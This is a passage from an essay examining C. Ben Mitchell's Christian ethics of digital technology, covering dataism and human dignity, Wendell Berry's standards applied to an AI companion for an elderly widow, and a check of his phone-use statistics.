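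This is a good reply to the charge of self-loathing, and Mitchell can't easily dismiss the desire behind it, since he looks forward to an endless bodily life himself. His real disagreement with More is about whether people should receive that life from God or try to make it, and whether they can be trusted to try. Hayles supports him on the question of trust. She complains that transhumanists write as if everyone would have access to the new technologies, and that they say little about population, scarce resources or the young people who would have to support the old.

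### Worth and treatment

Mitchell describes dataism as the view that "all of reality can be reduced to numbers", but he leaves out the part of Harari's definition that gives the strongest reason to think dataism threatens dignity. Miessler quotes the full definition in *Some thoughts on dataism*, and it adds that the value of anything "is determined by its contribution to data processing". By that standard, a woman with advanced dementia might be worth less than her phone. Anyone who believes in human dignity has to reject that standard.

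The clause about value is a separate claim, however, and it doesn't follow from the one about data. A cardiologist can describe the heart as a pump without diminishing her patients' worth. If a neuroscientist showed that memory and choice were computations, a newborn would still be somebody's child and, for Mitchell, would still bear God's image. People who base human worth on some special power of reason have the most reason to worry, because they might learn that a machine has it too. *Are we algorithms*, a critical response to Harari, argues more generally that scientific discoveries do not falsify ideas such as freedom and dignity. That seems right about dignity but less clearly right about freedom, since evidence about how people make decisions could at least count against some accounts of it.

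So Mitchell needs the claim about treatment, and a remark he made in 2004 gives him a way to state it. He said that scientists who removed a brain and kept the body alive would have "violated the human" without necessarily destroying it. On this view, dignity can be violated without being lost. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made the claim in secular terms. Weiss reports that he thought people dehumanize human beings when they adopt the computer as a metaphor for understanding themselves.

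Evidence could help show whether describing people as data processors leads others to treat them worse. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the mind as a computer or as something else, and see whether the first group gave less to a stranger or found it easier to refuse a patient costly care. They could also measure how long the same nurses spent at the bedside before and after a hospital began summarizing patients as risk scores. They would have to separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of money, because an employer may treat workers as entries in a spreadsheet simply to save money. Mitchell instead cites studies that link heavy use of digital media to anxiety, insomnia and poor concentration. Those studies concern how people use devices, not what they believe about minds.

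Harari offers a more relevant example in the Noema interview. A man applies for a job, an algorithm rejects him, and the company can't tell him why. This is a real indignity, but a clerk applying a secret rulebook could have inflicted it too, and the company could end it by giving reasons, without changing its theory of human nature. Harari also expects that villagers in Colombia who have no doctor will get excellent medical advice from their phones. The software has to treat them as sources of data to diagnose them, and this may be the first time their symptoms have received serious attention.

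### Respect that a chatbot cannot return

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue on secular grounds that the danger lies in the opposite mistake, treating machines like people. They start from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of dignity as the authority to make claims on one another. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did. In demanding it, you treat him as someone who can understand the demand and make demands of his own. Respect of this kind is reciprocal, and they argue that anyone who gives it to something that cannot return it accepts a lower place than their own.

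Van der Rijt and colleagues use the example of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's opinions would be humiliated, because the horse could never recognize theirs. They think people are in a similar position with today's chatbots, which they say imitate moral attitudes well but lack them. They see little harm in asking a chatbot for a weather forecast, but more in asking it to rearrange your week so that you don't neglect your family, because judging what counts as neglect takes a moral attitude. They consider companion chatbots the worst case, and argue that even if these relieve loneliness, a person who puts that benefit ahead of her dignity has failed in self-respect.

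Mitchell would share their unease about companions, which resembles Frost's complaint about Facebook friends. He could not accept the basis of their argument, because they base membership in the moral community on moral agency, which a newborn does not yet have. The newborn also undermines their argument in another way, since parents speak to a baby with great respect for weeks before getting a smile, and nobody thinks they have demeaned themselves. One-sided respect is therefore not degrading in itself. Deferring to something that has no authority may be degrading, but a person who types "please" to a chatbot out of habit is not deferring to it.

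The argument is most persuasive about complaints. A passenger who writes to a railway about a ruined journey wants a refund, but she also wants someone to admit that the company let her down. If a chatbot sends the refund with an apology, she gets her money, but nobody has admitted anything. Van der Rijt and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to respect her, but the failure is the company's, not hers. Mitchell could agree without adopting their theory of dignity, because the railway owed her an answer from a person.

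## How does Mitchell think people should decide which technologies to use?

Mitchell thinks that before adopting a technology, people should ask whether it will help them live well as human beings, and should be willing to refuse it. He gives this advice in his 2016 essay for college students, mostly with phones and social media in mind. It suits a device that someone can decline to buy, but is less helpful when a company or government uses AI on people who had no say.

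### Why he denies that technology is neutral

Mitchell calls unsophisticated the common claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use can be right or wrong. He argues that people adopt a tool because they assume it will make life better, and that nobody can call anything better without some idea of what a good life is. He thinks that idea is now almost always that fast is better than slow and efficient is better than inefficient. He credits the point to the philosopher Jacques Ellul and to a group of scholars at Calvin College.

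This argument shows that choosing a tool is a moral decision, but someone who thinks tools are neutral could agree. They could believe that a hammer is neutral and that it is still wrong to buy one with the rent money. To show that tools are not neutral, Mitchell needs his other claim, that every tool affects its user. His own history with email is a good example, because its effect on him did not depend on his using it for a bad purpose. As a doctoral student he checked it once or twice a day, since connecting took a long time and he rarely found much to read. By 2016 he was getting more email in an hour than he once got in whole days, an alert sounded for each message, and he admitted that his attention span had suffered.

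Mitchell assumes that people would mostly reject a technology they didn't think improved life, which is doubtful. A nurse uses her hospital's software because her job requires it, and a teenager joins an app because his friends are already there, though both may think life was better before.

*The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches from the Southern Baptist ethics commission (ERLC), makes the same case about AI. It holds that AI pushes people toward efficiency and convenience, so they should ask whether they should use it, not only whether they can. One of its examples is a pastor who lightly edits sermons that AI has drafted. Even if the sermons are sound, he has skipped the study that was supposed to change him before he taught anyone else.

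### The flourishing question and three recommendations

Mitchell's main question is "Does digital technology contribute to human flourishing?" Flourishing here means a life that goes well for the kind of creature a human being is. He allows that people could add up benefits and burdens, but he suspects it is more complicated than that. A video call and a dinner together might each take an hour and convey the same news, but he would still want to know what each does for people, who have bodies and need company.

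Mitchell thinks people should reject "uncritical, consumeristic" adoption of technology and have criteria in place before a new device goes on sale. He also thinks they should remember their humanity by using the seven features of human beings as benchmarks. In practice, he would resist technologies that make life less bodily and reject the kind of individualism that treats people as if they didn't belong to a community.

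Mitchell's last recommendation is to stop treating efficiency as the highest good. He imagines a candlelit dinner on his fiftieth wedding anniversary where his wife tells him he has been "the most efficient husband a woman could wish for". He would have to take this as an insult or a category mistake. He thinks efficiency is also the wrong standard for the relationship between parents and children, and for teaching, which he compares to training an apprentice.

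The example shows that efficiency is the wrong measure of a marriage, though it can still be good for one. A couple with a dishwasher has more time to talk, and Mitchell says that machines make room for leisure by doing chores faster. The value of efficiency depends on which activities people speed up. The ERLC makes a similar distinction. It thinks an AI assistant can greatly help with a church planter's paperwork, provided that nobody mistakes it for the pastor, but it strongly discourages sending a troubled church member to a chatbot for counseling.

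### Can people still choose?

Mitchell assumes, both in his advice and in his rejection of technological determinism, that people can refuse a technology. Yet he suspects that Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, is right to predict that the forces behind digital technology will "expand and harden" over the next thirty years.

The two positions are compatible, because Kelly is not a strict determinist. In Smithsonian magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compares technology to rain falling in a valley. Nobody can predict the path of a single drop, but the water will run downhill. He thinks telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. In a passage from his book included in Stratfor's *The Future According to Kevin Kelly* (2017), he also rejects the idea that every rerun of history would end with "teenagers tweeting every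 five minutes in 2016". Mitchell can accept this and still hold that any one teenager is free to put the phone away.

Mitchell and Kelly disagree about whether people should refuse technologies. Kelly says that prohibition doesn't work and that people can steer a technology only by using it. Mitchell admires people who decline, including the Amish and the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. He points out that the Luddites used hand looms and objected to factories because they were breaking up their communities. But the Luddites' defeat is a problem for his view, because each of them could refuse to work in a factory and the factories still put them out of business. Mitchell's defense of human agency shows that individuals can refuse a technology, but a trend can continue even when many of them do.

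Mitchell mentions the possibility that machines will outgrow human beings only once in the essay. He worries about people who are tempted to believe that technology will inevitably "outgrow human capacities", leaving us to either fight for our lives or submit to "servitude to the Machine". He treats this as a belief that might lead people to give up their humanity, and he doesn't say how likely machines are to outgrow us or what anyone should do about it. Three years later he signed the ERLC's statement, which says in its last article that AI will "far surpass many human abilities".

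### Wendell Berry's nine standards

Mitchell takes a sample set of criteria from Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and essayist. In *Why I Am Not Going To Buy A Computer*, Berry explained in 1987 that he wrote by hand and that his wife typed his work on a 1956 Royal typewriter. He didn't want his writing to depend on strip-mined coal, and he didn't want to lose the working partnership with his wife. More than thirty years later, he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*, that abstaining was part of trying "to keep myself whole as a human being".

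Suppose an 84-year-old widow lives alone, and her daughter, three hours away, is thinking of buying her an AI companion, a small speaker that chats with her, remembers her stories and reminds her to take her pills. The table shows how Berry's nine standards apply to the speaker.

| Berry's standard for a new tool | The AI companion |
|---|---|
| Costs less than what it replaces | Yes if it replaces a paid aide, no if it replaces a radio |
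| Is at least as small in scale | The speaker is small, but it relies on a distant data center |
| Does clearly and demonstrably better work | Possibly for pill reminders, but doubtful for company |
| Uses less energy | Less than the daughter's drive, more than a neighbor's walk across the street |
| Runs on solar energy, such as the body's, if possible | Not in most homes |
| An ordinary person with the right tools can repair it | No |
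| The owner can buy and repair it near home | She might buy it nearby, but could not get it repaired there |
| Comes from a small, privately owned shop that will repair it | Almost certainly not |
| Does not replace or disrupt anything good, including family and community ties | Depends on whether people visit or call less |

The companion does badly against these standards, but several of its failures have little to do with the widow. She couldn't repair a modern hearing aid either, and her daughter would be wrong to refuse her one for that reason. The last standard matters most here, and the daughter could check it by counting her mother's visits and phone calls for a month before the companion arrives and again three months later.

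The flourishing question is about the widow herself. The companion helps her live among other people if it reminds her about choir practice and calls her daughter for her. But if she stops answering the door because the speaker is easier company than her neighbor, it is training her to want the wrong thing. The ERLC raises this danger with the example of a lonely teenager attached to a chatbot, and concedes that such relationships are easier than human ones. The widow should also make the decision herself, since Mitchell thinks choosing is part of being human. I think that, on his view, she would be right to accept a companion that brings her more human contact, but her family would be wrong to use it as a reason to stay away.

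Some of the letters *Harper's* printed in reply to Berry apply to this case. One reader mocked him for having found a low-tech, energy-saving device called "Wife". Another said a computer frees spouses who don't want to provide unpaid labor. Berry answered that his wife might enjoy the work and might not be doing it for nothing. But a daughter who drives six hours every weekend may be exhausted, and people who follow a rule against disrupting anything good can overlook the strain on her. A companion that let her skip one weekend a month might be good for both women.

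A widow who has no visitors at all is a harder case. Mitchell would presumably want her church to visit her, and so would I. But if nobody comes, refusing the speaker leaves her in silence. DeLashmutt (2026) makes a related point in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* about institutions with few resources, for which resisting AI "can also be a luxury".

Berry's standards would also exclude medical advances that Mitchell praises. Coronary bypass surgery, for example, is expensive and uses equipment that no patient could repair and that doesn't come from a small local shop. Mitchell doesn't discuss this problem, but he admits that the criteria may seem "overly strict". He replies that Berry at least has a rationale for what he adopts, and that the list is "a good place to begin".

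That is a reasonable defense of having criteria, but it doesn't tell anyone which of Berry's to keep. Mitchell partly created this problem by presenting Berry's standards as rules for any new tool. Berry offered them for "my own work", so he can give up word processors and accept heart surgery without contradicting himself. Mitchell needs the flourishing question to explain why surgery is acceptable, and that question reduces the standards about price and repair to rules of thumb.

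### Two hundred phone checks a day

In one sentence of his essay, Mitchell cites a 2015 study as finding that the average adult checks their phone two hundred times a day and that Americans check their phones 8 billion times a day in total. These figures can't both be right. The U.S. Census Bureau (2016) estimated that 247,773,709 people aged 18 and over lived in the United States on July 1, 2015, so 8 billion checks a day would average at most about 32 per adult.

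- 8 billion checks ÷ 247.8 million adults = about 32 checks per adult.
- 200 checks × 247.8 million adults = about 49.6 billion checks.

The second total is about six times the one he gives. Counting children's checks would widen the gap, because fewer of the 8 billion would then belong to adults.

The figure of 8 billion phone checks a day comes from a survey that the consulting firm Deloitte (2015) released that December. According to Time, Deloitte multiplied an average of 46 checks a day by 185 million smartphone users, which gives about 8.5 billion. For the figure of two hundred checks a day per person, Mitchell's footnote cites the psychologist Mary Aiken, who also gives it in Big Think's *Cyber Addiction*. It may come from a British study, reported in The New York Review of Books, that found 221 checks a day, or one every 4.3 minutes. Mitchell's "about every five minutes" is close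 to that, so he or Aiken seems to have combined two surveys.

Two hundred checks a day is close to some survey results. 1190 Talk Radio's *Americans Check Their Phones 186 Times a Day in 2025* (2026) reports a survey that found 205 checks a day in 2024 and 186 a year later. Such surveys vary widely, and people are poor judges of their own habits. Mitchell's point holds even with Deloitte's lower figure of 46, which is about one check every 21 minutes over sixteen waking hours. That is often enough to form a habit, though much less alarming than every five minutes.

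It isn't clear whether Mitchell corrected the numbers when he turned the essay into a short book, *How Do We Live in a Digital World?* (2021). Newer ones were available, since Deloitte's *2018 Global Mobile Consumer Survey* (2018) had put the average at 52. Mitchell made few changes to the opening. He repeats the passages on neutrality and on Kelly almost word for word, and he keeps the line about machines outgrowing human capacities. He still names AI only in a list of "emerging biotechnologies", next to robotics and genetic augmentation, and none of the book's five chapters is devoted to AI.

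### When someone else makes the choice

Mitchell ends the 2016 essay with practical tips, many of them borrowed. He suggests turning off notifications, waiting seven minutes into a conversation before reaching for a phone, and taking a regular "digital Sabbath", even if only for twenty minutes. These are sensible habits for a student with a smartphone, but they don't help much with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages, scheduling workers or approving payments. An agent's decisions can affect people who don't own a device.

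Refusing to use AI at work has similar limits. Sol (2026), in *Conscientious AI objectors*, describes personnel departments preparing for employees to request religious exemptions from using AI tools. An exemption might spare a bookkeeper from writing prompts, but her employer could still let an AI agent set her hours or decide which of her expense claims to pay.

Berry faced a version of this objection in 1987, when a reader proposed reforming the energy companies instead of giving up computers. Berry replied that he believed in putting pressure on politicians, but his first duty was to reduce his own consumption. His reasoning makes sense for coal, because burning less does a little good whatever other people do, but it makes less sense for a hospital's AI agent, which will handle a patient's case the same way whether or not she has a smartphone.

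The ERLC goes somewhat further than Mitchell's essay. Most of its twelve cases concern pastors and church members, but in one the church itself deploys AI. Visitors write their names on a card, and the church's software gathers more information about them from outside sources. The commission calls this an unwise use of AI, partly because the visitors never agreed to it. It also criticizes companies for releasing "agents" that blur the line between people and machines, though it addresses the families who use such products more than the companies that sell them. In June, Waggoner (2026) reported in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry* on a newer Southern Baptist statement, which is also meant for pastors and ministers.

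The guide's best material on institutions is the 2019 statement that Mitchell signed, which is reprinted in the appendices. The signers say that the public has a role in shaping AI policy and that neither developers nor governments should set the norms alone. They also say that no one should give AI the authority to govern, that human beings bear "full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system" in warfare, and that informed consent is not enough to make a use of personal data right. By signing, Mitchell endorsed these broader principles, although his own essay offers little beyond advice about personal habits.

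Other conservatives have begun asking the people in charge similar questions. *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, complains that lawmakers and developers think too often about efficiency, speed and scale, and asks what people want from AI. *Offloading Ourselves*, in The New Atlantis, a journal Mitchell recommends to his readers, reports that the American Enterprise Institute has set up a council of nineteen thinkers on AI because the White House had not created one. Such a council can't make companies answer the questions it raises, even if they are the right ones.

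Suppose the widow's insurer, rather than her daughter, supplies the AI companion, and the system can cancel her aide's visits whenever she sounds well. She can unplug the speaker, but the aide still won't come. We can see what has gone wrong by asking Mitchell's question about flourishing, since the insurer has saved money by taking away her one regular visitor. But the insurer is the one that needs to ask it, and it may not want to. A law requiring a named employee to approve each cancellation and hear her appeal would protect her better than any habit of her own.
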